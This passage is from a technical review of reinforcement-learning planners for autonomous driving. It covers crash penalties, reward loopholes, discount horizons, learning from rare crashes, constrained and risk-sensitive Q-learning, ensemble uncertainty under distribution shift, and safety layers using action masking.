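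Raising the crash penalty may also have no effect if training clips large errors, as it did in Hoel and colleagues' work. With a crash probability of 4% and a penalty of 10, the correct value of changing lanes is 94.6. With their limit of 1 on each error, the estimate settles at about 98.96, and it stays there even if the penalty is 10 million. The distortion is smaller when danger builds up over several steps, because each error is then smaller.

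The convolutional planners nevertheless avoided every collision in testing, probably because the surrounding cars kept to their lanes and well-timed overtaking carried little risk. In real traffic, a planner has to choose between speed and safety much more often.

### Loopholes

A reward can also favour behaviour that nobody intended. For example, the lorry with no lane-change penalty drove between two lanes because its planner kept commanding changes in opposite directions. The planner could reverse each change before the lorry had completed it, and nothing in the reward penalised this.

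The 1-point penalty removed the loophole but discourages some sensible lane changes. On an open road, moving away from an erratic driver increases the expected reward only if it lowers the probability of a crash by at least 0.9 percentage points.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe a more recent loophole. They trained planners by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with copies of the same policy driving all the moving vehicles. The simulator represented each traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and a car lost points for crossing it on red. The line did not cover the oncoming lane, and in CARLA tests the planner sometimes drove round it on the wrong side of the road.

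Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this loophole. Most of the others happened when the light changed after the car had crossed the line. CARLA counted these as violations, but the training reward did not. The planner also often failed to stop at stop signs. The reward had no term for stopping there, because the map did not distinguish stop signs from the much more common give-way signs. In 62% of the 117 cases they watched, there was no other vehicle to give way to, but in 14% the planner created a dangerous situation by failing to stop. They used PPO, not Q-learning, but a Q-learner trained on the same reward would have the same incentives.

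### Eight tests of published rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines rewards from 19 publications, ten of them in detail, and presents eight tests for them. Failing any of the first four tests in the table below reveals a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a style of driving instead of measuring outcomes? | Clearly in 13 of 19, arguably in 2 more |
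| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 rank a crash halfway to the destination above staying parked |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | All 9 accept more crashes than a drunk 16- to 17-year-old driver has |
| Has the planner learned a loophole? | One mild case, in a racing game |
| Are important outcomes missing? | No count |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | 8 of the 8 who described their process |
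| Is the published description incomplete? | 9 of 10 |

The risk test finds the crash rate at which a reward scores driving no higher than staying parked. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a planner could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk teenagers are estimated to and still score higher than a parked car. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, but the gap is too large for that to change the conclusion.

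The reward used by Hoel and colleagues was not in the sample, but it also fails the ranking test. It gives slightly more for driving at full speed for ten seconds and then crashing than for standing still forever. It gives far more for driving safely than for either, so a planner that can drive safely would not maximise its reward by crashing. The ranking matters when every way of driving carries a serious risk, for instance on ice.

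An untrained agent crashes often, so if the penalty for crashing is too high, it may correctly learn that standing still is its best option and never improve. This gives designers a reason to keep the penalty low. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving improves.

A large crash penalty can pass the ranking test and still allow far too much risk. For motorway merging, Yan and colleagues subtracted 320 points for a collision, in episodes of up to 320 steps worth at most 1 point each. On Knox and colleagues' undiscounted method, a crash halfway scores at best −160, staying parked scores 0, and a full drive scores up to 320. Driving can therefore score higher on average than staying parked as long as more than one trip in three succeeds. At the simulation's top speed of 10 m/s, that threshold amounts to one crash every 400 metres.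 For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

Knox and colleagues also propose measuring every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, six seconds are worth about 3 cents. Saving those six seconds would justify a one-in-300,000 chance of a $10,000 collision, or a one-in-350-million chance of a fatal one. Both chances are far smaller than one in 26. Some outcomes are harder to price, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late.

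Another approach has a language model judge the driving. Anvar, Chen and colleagues (*Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, 2025) trained a DQN in highway-env and used two small language models to score its actions during training. This improved safety in several settings but slowed the car. When the language models chose the actions themselves, one avoided collisions in 91% of motorway episodes by driving at about 20.7 m/s. This was close to the lowest allowed speed, although its instructions set a target of about 30 m/s when safe. The DQN without a language model also slowed as it became safer. Between 20,000 and 50,000 training steps, its share of collision-free episodes rose from 63% to 89%, while its average speed fell from 28.3 to 26.8 m/s. These DQN figures come from a single seed, so the exact trade-off is uncertain.

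### How far ahead the reward counts

The discount factor limits how much a future crash matters now. The weights of all future rewards add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, a number of steps known as the discount horizon. A reward that many steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. The horizon in seconds also depends on how often the planner makes a decision:

| Planner | $\gamma$ | Time per decision | Horizon |
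|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL, city driving (2018) | 0.9 | 0.1 s | 1 s |
| Racing game (2018) | 0.99 | 0.033 s | 3.3 s |
| Yan and colleagues, motorway (2026) | 0.99 | 0.125 s | 12.5 s |
| Junctions with blocked views (2018) | 0.99 | 0.2 s | 20 s |
| City driving from above (2019) | 0.99 | 0.4 s | 40 s |
| Hoel and colleagues, motorway (2018) | 0.99 | 1 s | 100 s |
| Motorway with a varying number of cars (2019) | 0.99 | 2 s | 200 s |

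The figures for the other five planners come from Knox and colleagues, who got many of them directly from the researchers. The junction planner could also hold an action for several steps, and the figure for Yan and colleagues assumes a decision at every simulation step. Anvar and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.98, which gives a horizon of 50 steps, or 50 seconds at highway-env's default of one decision per second.

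Six of the seven planners in the table use a discount factor of 0.99, yet their horizons range from about 3 to 200 seconds. Designers seem to choose this value more out of habit than by considering how many seconds of driving should count.

With a short horizon, a planner can give too little weight to a crash until it is too late to avoid. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² takes five seconds to stop. With CIRL's settings, a penalty of 100 points five seconds away counts as only 0.5 points. This matters less at city speeds, because a car travelling at 30 km/h can stop in about 1.4 seconds, and the same penalty 1.4 seconds away still counts as 23 points.

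Shortening the horizon also reduces the future reward the car would lose in a crash. In the lane-change example, cutting it from 100 to 12.5 seconds raises the acceptable crash probability from 3.9% to 6.0%. But with a longer horizon, the errors described in the previous section can build up over more steps.

### Learning from crashes that hardly ever happen

The planner can learn from even a well-chosen crash penalty only if its training data contains crashes. If one stored transition in 100,000 is a crash, a batch of 32 contains one about every 3,125 updates. At one decision per second and 25 m/s, this rate equals one crash every 2,500 km, far more often than human drivers crash. At the US rate of one per 800,000 km, a batch would contain a crash about once in a million updates, and a buffer of 500,000 transitions would usually contain none.

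Random exploration produces more crashes, but mostly simple ones, such as moving into an occupied lane. It gives the planner little experience of what happens when another driver makes a rare mistake. Prioritised replay can sample stored crashes more often, but this risks the instability described earlier and cannot supply kinds of crash that never happened in training.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that the problem lies in the objective itself. Suppose an ordinary drive has a return between −1 and 1, and an accident has probability $p$ and return $-r$. Accidents then change the expected return by only $-pr$. If this is tiny, a reckless policy that overtakes more often can score higher than a careful one. To keep the accident probability below $p$, the penalty $r$ must therefore be much larger than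 $1/p$. But the variance of the return is then

$$\operatorname{Var}[R]\ \ge\ pr^2-\big(pr+1-p\big)^2\ \approx\ pr^2$$

which is larger than $r$. Take their example of $p=10^{-9}$ and, generously, let $r$ be only $10^9$. The standard deviation is about 32,000, while ordinary drives differ by at most 2 points. Estimating the average return to within about 0.1 points would take around 100 billion drives.

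A standard way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline from each return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this does not solve the problem, because the baseline is just as hard to estimate. They also show that if the probability of an accident on each drive is $p$, a learner needs $1/p$ drives on average to see one.

The variance argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which learn from the returns of whole drives. A DQN learns from one-step targets, so a crash at the end of a drive does not disturb every earlier target. But the network still has to average over the rare outcome wherever the crash becomes likely, and any method needs $1/p$ drives if accidents are as rare in its training drives as on the road.

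They propose learning only the driving strategy and leaving safety to fixed constraints in a trajectory planner. They also make strategic decisions less often, which shortens some learning problems from about 250 steps to 20 or 30. They tested this with private software and describe the result as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment.

In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) instead propose changing the training data to learn about safety only from critical moments. If ordinary driving contributes nothing on average to the safety gradient, leaving it out does not bias the estimate. Under a further independence assumption, which they consider reasonable early in training, leaving it out also reduces the variance at least in proportion to the rarity of critical moments. If one moment in a million is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least a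 million.

It is hard to decide which moments are critical. Liu and Feng stress that the planner has to learn from near misses as well as crashes, because near misses show how a crash can be avoided. Even in a drive that ends in a crash, most moments before another driver's mistake may be irrelevant.

In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) train the planner against an adversary, a second policy that disturbs it. The adversary can disturb the planner only a limited amount, so it learns to act when a disturbance is most likely to cause a crash. The planner learns to balance safety with efficiency in response. This training can expose the planner to many more dangerous moments than ordinary traffic would, but if they are too frequent or too unlike real ones, the planner may become needlessly cautious.

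Sisask and colleagues relied largely on the amount of training. One of their planners trained on the equivalent of 57 years of driving and the other on 630. Crowded scenes also helped, with 32 vehicles in a square 200 metres across, some with almost no penalty for collisions. The planner with 57 years of experience had 15 collisions with other vehicles across three CARLA benchmarks, broadly in line with Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system. The planner with 630 years had higher collision rates on all three. The two planners used different kinds of network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of experience, but the extra data clearly did not make up for the other differences. It also did not close the loophole at the traffic lights.

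### Constraints in place of penalties

Instead of choosing a penalty, designers can set a limit. A constrained Markov decision process has a separate cost for unsafe events, and the planner maximises its return while keeping the expected cost $J_C$ below a limit $\kappa$:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le\kappa$$

The Lagrangian method, a common approach, subtracts $\lambda\,(J_C-\kappa)$ from the return and adjusts $\lambda$ during training. $\lambda$ rises when the cost $J_C$ is above the limit $\kappa$ and falls when it is below. Designers can therefore set a limit such as "at most one crash per million kilometres", which is easier to justify than a penalty of 10 or 10,000.

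However, although the algorithm chooses $\lambda$, it is still a penalty. To rule out all but one-in-a-million gambles in the lane-change example, $\lambda$ would have to reach about 4.2 million, and the variance problem would return. Training must also estimate $J_C$, which is hard when unsafe events are rare. Because the limit applies to an average, a planner can meet it while taking a large risk in one situation.

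*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tested five constrained algorithms on scenarios from recorded traffic. Collisions and leaving the road each added 2 penalty points. On 1,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the average penalty per scenario ranged from 1.15 to 2.61, compared with 0.16 for the reference expert drives.

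Each planner then received a prediction of how soon the next violation might come. On the Waymo data, this lowered the cost for four of the five algorithms, to between 1.25 and 1.60, and left the fifth almost unchanged. On nuPlan, it lowered the cost for three algorithms but more than doubled it for the other two, in one case from 2.49 to 5.17. All five algorithms were on-policy, so the results may not carry over to Q-learning, which is off-policy.

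Yan and colleagues tested a constrained DQN, with mixed results. On a two-lane road, it avoided collisions in 96.9% of test episodes, against 8.6% for a plain DQN. It did worse than the plain DQN when merging (57.1% against 97.3%) and when leaving the motorway (40.0% against 62.1%). The plain DQN's 8.6% is so low that poor tuning may explain part of the gain on the two-lane road.

### Judging an action by its worst outcomes

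An ordinary Q-value is an average return, so a safe action and a gamble with the same mean have the same Q-value. A distributional Q-function estimates the whole distribution of possible returns, so the planner can choose actions using a risk measure. A common one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes.

Take the lane change again, with a crash probability of 2%. Its average value is 96.8, so an ordinary DQN prefers it to waiting, which is worth 94.8. The worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 2% that end in a crash, at −10 each, and another 3% at 99. Their average is 55.4, so a planner using CVaR with $\alpha$ = 5% waits. For $p\le\alpha$, the value is

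$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = 99-109\,\frac{p}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ = 5%, the measure therefore weights a crash as if it were 20 times as likely as it is. The acceptable risk falls from 3.9% to 0.19%, or about one crash in 520 attempts, which is still far too dangerous for a routine manoeuvre.

A smaller $\alpha$ makes the planner more careful, but its decisions then depend on the rarest outcomes, which the network estimates least accurately. For example, if the network represents the returns with 200 equally likely values, a crash with a probability of 0.1% may not appear among them.

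Estimating the full distribution of returns does not correct a poor reward either. A distributional planner from 2019 used one of the seven rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked. It earned up to 1 point per simulator frame for speed and 0.5 for each overtaking manoeuvre, and lost 10 for a collision, so ten frames at top speed offset the penalty for a crash.

### Reward machines

A reward machine divides a task into stages and gives each stage its own reward. It is a finite-state machine, meaning that it is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them according to rules. It can therefore reward "overtake, then return to the right-hand lane" as a sequence, which a reward based only on the present scene cannot do.

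Yan and colleagues' reward function distinguishes four states. Two are for keeping the lane, with either a safe or an unsafe gap to the vehicle in front. The other two are for changing lanes, with either all four surrounding gaps safe or at least one unsafe. The reward is the vehicle's speed divided by its desired speed in the safe states, and zero in the unsafe ones.

This eases the problem of crashes being rare in training, because the planner loses reward at every step it drives too close, whether or not it crashes, and unsafe gaps are far more common than crashes. But the benefit depends on the rule for a safe gap, which assumes particular reaction times and braking rates. The design also makes little use of a reward machine's ability to keep track of earlier stages. Its four states depend only on the present situation and the chosen target lane, so an ordinary formula could give the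 same reward.

Yan and colleagues tested how much each part of their system contributed on a two-lane road where other cars sometimes forced their way into the planner's lane. The complete system avoided collisions in 92.9% of episodes. Without the reward machine, it avoided them in 87.1%, and the average test score fell from 155 to 70. When they instead removed the networks that supply a substitute whenever a safety rule rejects an action, the system avoided collisions in only 38.8% of episodes. The reward machine improved the driving, but most of the protection against crashes came from checking actions against the safety rules.

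## What happens in traffic unlike the training traffic?

A Q-network gives every action a value even in unfamiliar traffic, and those values do not show whether it has trained on anything similar. It can therefore give a dangerous action a much higher value than the safe ones, and the planner will choose it. Researchers have mainly tried training the planner in more varied traffic, and training several networks so that the car can drive cautiously when the networks disagree. Both methods have prevented collisions in simulation, but they still fail in some kinds of unfamiliar traffic.

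Driving planners are likely to face distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and in use, because training traffic is often uniform. Delavari and colleagues report that planners in CARLA often train only among the simulator's own law-abiding drivers, with no reckless drivers or jaywalking pedestrians. Many studies then test them on only one or two kinds of scene.

### A value for every input

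A Q-network is a formula that turns any set of input numbers into Q-values. Many driving planners use Q-networks built from rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The output of such a network is made up of straight-line pieces, and it continues in a straight line far enough outside the training range.

Suppose a planner is driving a lorry at 25 m/s behind a slow vehicle and can pull out in front of a car approaching from behind in the next lane. No car in training exceeded 35 m/s, so the closing speed never exceeded 10 m/s. The network has learned a value for pulling out of 95 at a closing speed of 5 m/s and 93 at 10 m/s. If a car approaches at 55 m/s, the closing speed is 30 m/s, and linear extrapolation gives pulling out a value of 85. Staying behind the slow vehicle has a value of 80, so the planner pulls out and crashes, which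 has an actual value of −10.

The 5-point gap between the two actions is the network's estimate of how much the choice matters, not a measure of its confidence. On an empty motorway, where the choice matters little, even perfectly accurate estimates differ by just 1 point. The gap can also grow as the traffic becomes less like the training traffic, because the estimates for the two actions follow straight lines with different slopes, which end up far apart.

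An empty road can also be unfamiliar to a planner trained in traffic. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Policies*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) trained planners on camera images among other cars at five places in a CARLA town, then tested them with and without those cars. At the roundabout, removing the traffic raised the DQN planner's rate of collisions with road objects from 0 to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. TD3's rate rose from 0 to 0.59, but DDPG's fell from 0.9 to 0.7. On the straight road, the DQN planner strayed from its lane far less without traffic. The planners trained for only about 800 episodes, with very small replay buffers, so poor training may explain some of these errors.

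### An ensemble that can disagree

To detect unfamiliar traffic, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, replaced the single Q-network with an ensemble of ten. Each member, numbered $k$, adds together the outputs of two networks:

$$Q_k = f_k + \beta\,p_k$$

Each of the ten sums $f_k + \beta p_k$ combines two networks that take the state and return one number per action. Training adjusts $f_k$, while $p_k$, a random prior function, keeps its random initial weights. The factor $\beta$ sets the influence of $p_k$. In familiar scenes, training pulls all ten sums towards similar targets, so each $f_k$ learns to cancel the effect of its own $p_k$. The networks have not been trained to do this in unfamiliar scenes, so the ten sums tend to differ there.

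The members also learn from different data, since each new transition enters each member's replay buffer with probability one half. In each training episode, one randomly chosen member drives the whole time, so the agent explores without epsilon-greedy choices. Training for five million steps took 72 hours, compared with 36 hours for a single DQN.

The uncertainty measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation $\sigma_Q$ of the ten Q-values divided by their mean $\bar Q$:

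$$c_v(s,a)=\frac{\sigma_Q(s,a)}{\bar Q(s,a)}$$

After training, the planner picks the action with the highest mean value among those whose $c_v$ is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it stays in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s². In ordinary test traffic, the $c_v$ of the chosen action settled at around 0.01, so Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02. At a mean value of 95, this threshold allows a standard deviation of up to 1.9 points.

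This measure is weak in one respect, because it depends on the size of the values as well as on the disagreement. The same disagreement of 1.9 points gives a ratio of 0.02 at a mean of 95 but 0.2 at a mean of 9.5. When the mean is near zero, the ratio can be huge even if the networks almost agree. When the mean is negative, the ratio is negative, so any action would pass unless the program uses the absolute value.

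### A stopped car and a speeding one

The motorway simulation had a 16-metre lorry with a top speed of 25 m/s and 25 cars with desired speeds of 15 to 35 m/s. Both the ensemble and a Double DQN soon learned to avoid collisions in this traffic, although the DQN occasionally crashed later in training. Hoel and colleagues then tested both planners on situations that never occurred in training.

In one case, a stationary car blocked the lorry's lane 300 metres ahead, and slower vehicles filled the next lane. The DQN braked too late and hit the car. The ensemble would also have crashed if it had chosen the action with the highest mean value, which was to keep the same speed. The uncertainty check prevented this. As soon as the car came within the lorry's 200-metre sensor range, $c_v$ exceeded the threshold and the lorry braked hard. It had enough room, because it needs about 78 metres to stop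 at 4 m/s².

In the other scenario, a car came up from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s while a slow vehicle held up the lorry. The DQN pulled out and caused a collision. The ensemble also gave lane changes the highest values, but their $c_v$ stayed above 0.025 until the car had passed. Gentle braking in lane had a $c_v$ of about 0.015, below the threshold of 0.02, so the lorry braked and overtook afterwards. These values were much closer to the threshold than those with oncoming vehicles, where $c_v$ was consistently above 0.2.

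The DQN crashed in both of these situations and the ensemble in neither, but two selected cases do not give a collision rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) tested the method more systematically. Four times a second, the planner decided whether to cross, give way or follow one of up to four other cars. Three quarters of those cars drove through the intersection whatever the planner did.

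In training, the other cars' desired speeds ranged from 8 to 12 m/s. On 100 test episodes with the same range, the ensemble had fewer collisions than the DQN but still had some. In one of them, its uncertainty rose sharply before the crash, as it failed to brake. With the fallback turned on at a threshold of 0.2, the ensemble had no collisions. The ensemble can therefore also flag situations that are possible but rare in training.

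In the next test, the other cars drove at fixed speeds between 10 and 20 m/s. At 20 m/s, the DQN and the ensemble without its fallback could be hit after wrongly predicting that they would cross first. With the fallback, the ensemble avoided almost all collisions, and it used the fallback more often as the speed rose.

The fallback did not avoid every collision. A warning helps only if it comes while the car can still stop, and there is less time at higher speeds. The fallback could also brake at up to 10 m/s², which is about the limit for tyres on a dry road, so the same warning could come too late on a wet one.

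### When the networks agree on a gamble

The networks can agree on the value of an unsafe action. The lane change in the previous section has a 4% chance of a crash. If all ten networks have learned that risk correctly, each gives the lane change a value of 94.6 and $c_v$ is zero. The danger comes from chance in the traffic (aleatoric uncertainty), not from a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty).

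*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) combines an ensemble with distributional Q-functions. The spread of each member's distribution indicates how much the outcome depends on chance, and differences between members indicate a lack of knowledge.

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the same distinction. One of its measures of missing knowledge is how much the members differ in CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes.

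An example shows why this can help. Suppose three networks put the chance of a crash at 1%, 2% and 3%:

| Estimated crash probability | Mean return | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.9 | 77.2 |
| 2% | 96.8 | 55.4 |
| 3% | 95.7 | 33.6 |

The means give a $c_v$ of about 0.009, well below the motorway threshold, even though the highest risk estimate is three times the lowest. The CVaR values give a ratio of about 0.32, which would trigger a warning. But networks estimate CVaR less accurately than the mean, so using CVaR may also cause more false alarms.

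### Eight kinds of surrounding driver

The other remedy is to make training traffic more varied. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang and colleagues compared eight models of surrounding drivers. Three were rule-based, and each combined MOBIL with a model of speed, either the IDM or the older Gipps or Krauß model. Three were neural networks that imitated drivers recorded on German motorways. The last two accelerated and steered at random.

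| Model | Type | Crash rate | Rate of leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps | Rules | 0% | 0% |
| Krauß | Rules | 0% | 0% |
| IDM | Rules | 0.06% | 0% |
| Simple network | Imitation | 63% | 75% |
| Mixture density network | Imitation | 49% | 41% |
| Attention network | Imitation | 45% | 5% |
| Random | Random | 91% | 52% |
| Random, stronger steering | Random | 98% | 87% |

The researchers trained a DQN planner in highway-env against each traffic model, using three seeds, and tested every planner for 100 episodes in each of the eight types of traffic. For the tests, they fitted new versions of the models to separate recordings, so a planner had to do more than learn the quirks of one fitted model to perform well.

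Planners trained in rule-based traffic generally did badly among the imitation drivers, while those trained in imitation traffic usually did fairly well among rule-based drivers. This makes sense because rule-based drivers almost never crash or swerve, so a planner trained only among them has had little practice with such behaviour. A planner trained in the more chaotic imitation traffic has had that practice, and rule-based drivers are easier to predict.

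Planners trained in the test traffic did not always score best. In IDM traffic, the planner trained with the IDM had an average reward of 26.9, and five of the other seven planners scored higher, all of them trained in the other rule-based traffic or in imitation traffic. Planners trained in random traffic did poorly overall, so difficult traffic helps only if it has patterns to learn. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the imitation drivers' mistakes work somewhat like adversarial training.

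These results do not show that imitation drivers drive more like people. Drivers that crash about half the time are unrealistic, and no standard measure of realism consistently predicted which traffic was best for training. The planners trained for 40,000 steps, compared with at least two million for the lorry planner of 2018. Their discount factor of 0.8 gave a horizon of about five decisions. The study compared average rewards, so its results may not hold for collision rates alone.

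More training in the same traffic may not help. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports tests of PPO planners that trained among copies of themselves. These planners had almost no collisions in that traffic. Among IDM drivers, which are predictable but were unfamiliar to the planners, they had about ten times as many. The gap did not shrink steadily over as many as 100 billion steps of experience.

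The paper describes Gigaflow's training as a better, though demanding, solution. Gigaflow varies the weights in the reward, so the simulated drivers behave differently from one another. Its training took ten days and covered 1.6 billion kilometres.

The evidence that varied training traffic helps is weaker for recorded traffic. Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained ten planners (five algorithms, each with and without a prediction of the next safety violation) on Waymo scenarios and again on nuPlan scenarios. The Waymo scenarios had more vehicles on average (85 versus 52), longer routes and more intersections.

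On Waymo scenarios, nuPlan-trained planners had higher safety costs than their Waymo-trained counterparts in nine of ten cases. On nuPlan scenarios, Waymo-trained planners had higher costs than their counterparts in only five cases, and clearly lower costs in four. This fits the idea that more varied training transfers better. But the datasets differ in many ways, including nuPlan's larger number of pedestrians, so variety may not be the cause.

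### When the sensors are wrong

A planner can also fail in familiar traffic if its sensor readings are wrong. Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random noise to simulated lidar distances. For one algorithm, the safety cost rose from about 2 to over 10 even at fairly low noise. When the algorithm also received the prediction of the next violation as an input, the safety cost stayed below 3 at every noise level tested. The extra input made the planner's commands less sensitive to changes in the measurements. The tests used only Gaussian noise, which is simpler than the errors caused by rain or a dirty sensor.

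Deliberate disturbances are a harsher test. In the study by Wei and colleagues, the car had to turn left across traffic at an intersection, and the adversary could alter its observations at no more than five moments in a drive. The table gives the share of drives that ended in a collision:

| Planner | No disturbance | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| SAC | 11% | 57% | 87% | 91% |
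| TD3 | 13% | 58% | 83% | 90% |
| Earlier robust method, constant disturbance in training | 18% | 52% | 58% | 65% |
| Wei and colleagues' method, occasional disturbance in training | 0% | 4% | 4% | 39% |

PPO had no collisions in undisturbed traffic but crashed in most drives under the smallest disturbance, so a good result in undisturbed traffic is weak evidence of robustness. The earlier robust method had the most collisions in undisturbed traffic, which Wei and colleagues attribute to a lack of normal driving in its training. They trained their own planner on a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed moments and penalized it for reacting very differently to the two.

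That planner was also slower, averaging about 11.0 m/s in undisturbed traffic compared with 12.8 m/s for SAC, so some of its safety may come from caution. It still crashed in more than a third of drives under the largest disturbance. These crash rates describe a worst case and do not predict how often ordinary sensor errors would cause a crash.

An ensemble may not detect sensor errors. In the earlier MOBIL example, pulling out failed the safety test with the faster car 40 metres behind but passed at 60 metres. If a sensor reports 60 metres when the true distance is 40, the input still resembles the training traffic, and all ten networks may rate pulling out as safe.

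### More varied training or a warning?

Varied training seems better than warnings for situations engineers can foresee, because it can teach the planner what to do, while a warning can only trigger a switch to something simpler. For example, a planner that often encounters stopped vehicles should learn to slow down early or change lanes, not make an emergency stop each time.

The fallback also has to be safe. Hard braking worked for a stopped car ahead, but it could cause a crash if another vehicle were following closely. At four decisions a second, a false alarm on one decision in a thousand would make the car brake hard about every four minutes. A separate check based on vehicle physics could rule out some unsafe actions without relying on the networks' uncertainty.

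Comparisons across several kinds of traffic support varied training but also show its limits. Planners learned little from random traffic, and those trained with constant disturbances drove worse in normal conditions. Training also cannot cover every situation on real roads, and even varied simulated traffic may differ from real traffic in important ways.

Evidence that a planner's uncertainty can warn of failure now goes beyond the small tests of 2020. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) tests a planner that estimates its uncertainty by switching off random parts of its network and measuring how much the output changes. The researchers sorted 113,000 simulated drives on new maps into ten groups by uncertainty. The share of drives that ended in a collision, off the road or short of the destination was 1.0% in the least uncertain group and 15.0% in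 the most uncertain.

The uncertainty estimates are useful for finding difficult scenes but are a poor trigger for an emergency stop. About 85% of the drives in the most uncertain group succeeded, so most interventions there would have been unnecessary. The least uncertain group still had failures, which a warning based on uncertainty would miss. The study used new maps, but it does not establish that the estimates would stay accurate among very different drivers.

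The same planner also uses uncertainty to make its training more varied. Simulated drivers earn a reward for making their neighbours uncertain, so they create difficult interactions. Hoel and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that uncertainty could guide training in this way. The approach is promising because it uses uncertainty as a warning of gaps in the training, and a false alarm at that stage wastes only some computing time.

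Both remedies can miss differences that the planner cannot observe. Suppose every simulated driver brakes when a car pulls out in front, but a real driver is looking at a phone. If the positions and speeds match a familiar scene, nothing in the input would make the ensemble's members disagree. More varied training would help only if it included inattentive drivers and gave the planner some way to recognise them, such as a record of each car's movement over the last few seconds.

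## Can a safety layer guarantee that the planner does not crash?

A safety layer can guarantee that the car will not crash, but only while assumptions hold about its brakes, its sensors, the other drivers and the room it has to escape. The layer is separate from the planner and blocks or alters any action that a rule or model classifies as unsafe. Penalties and limits on expected cost only discourage unsafe actions, and a fallback triggered by uncertainty acts only when the planner's networks disagree. A safety layer instead checks each action against a model of how vehicles move, so the check need not depend on what the planner has learned. In simulations where other cars break the assumptions, planners with safety layers still crash.

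### Removing unsafe actions from a Q-network's list

With a Q-network, the layer removes the unsafe actions before the planner picks the one with the highest value. If the network assigns 95 to pulling out and 80 to staying in lane, and the layer rejects pulling out, the planner stays in lane. This is called action masking. During exploration, random actions must also come from the shortened list.

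Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the mask to the training target as well:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s')}Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s')$ is the set of actions that the layer would allow in the next state. Without this restriction, the target could include rewards that the planner can never collect, as with the impossible motion primitives described earlier.

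*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which a safety mask added only after training leads to a worse choice than a mask included in the Q-learning target. A planner first chooses between two branches. The first branch offers a return of 3 by an unsafe route or 1 by a safe route, and the second offers a safe return of 2. Ordinary Q-learning values the first branch at 3, so the planner enters it, and the mask then leaves only the route worth 1. With the mask in the target, the first branch is valued at 1, so the planner takes the second.

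The same thing can happen on a motorway. Suppose pulling out early into a large gap is worth 95, while driving up behind a lorry and then squeezing into a small gap is worth 97. The planner drives up to the lorry, the layer rejects the small gap, and the car is stuck in a position worth 80. A planner trained with the mask would have learned to pull out early.

A mask added after training also causes a distribution shift, because it changes the states that the planner meets. During training, the car went through the small gap and collected data on the open road beyond it. With the mask, it spends much of its time close behind the lorry, where it may have little experience.

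Kalweit and colleagues tested both versions in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, with 20 to 80 vehicles and ten training runs for each method. The planner only chose lanes. It had to change lanes safely and at most twice in ten seconds, and keep right when there was room. The version with the constraints in its target met all of them and drove close to its desired speed. The version masked only after training did not change lanes in any run. Both had the safety check when driving, so they differed in how well they drove within the rules rather than in how many unsafe lane changes they made.

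They also trained the constrained planner on about 20,000 transitions from recordings of German motorways. In simulated traffic of 20 to 40 vehicles, it did as well as the planner trained in simulation, but the two differed more with 50 or more vehicles. The limit on lane changes was less firm than the other rules because it relied on a learned estimate of how many lane changes the planner would make.

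### Correcting a continuous command

A continuous actor has no list to shorten, so the layer usually replaces its command with the nearest safe one. This is called action projection:

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{\hat a\,\in\,\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\lVert a-\hat a\rVert$$

If the actor outputs an acceleration of +1 m/s² and the layer allows nothing above −2 m/s², the car brakes at 2 m/s², the nearest allowed value. If the actor also controls steering, the car might avoid an obstacle by braking or by steering, and which of these is nearest to the actor's output depends on how many degrees of steering count as much as 1 m/s² of braking.

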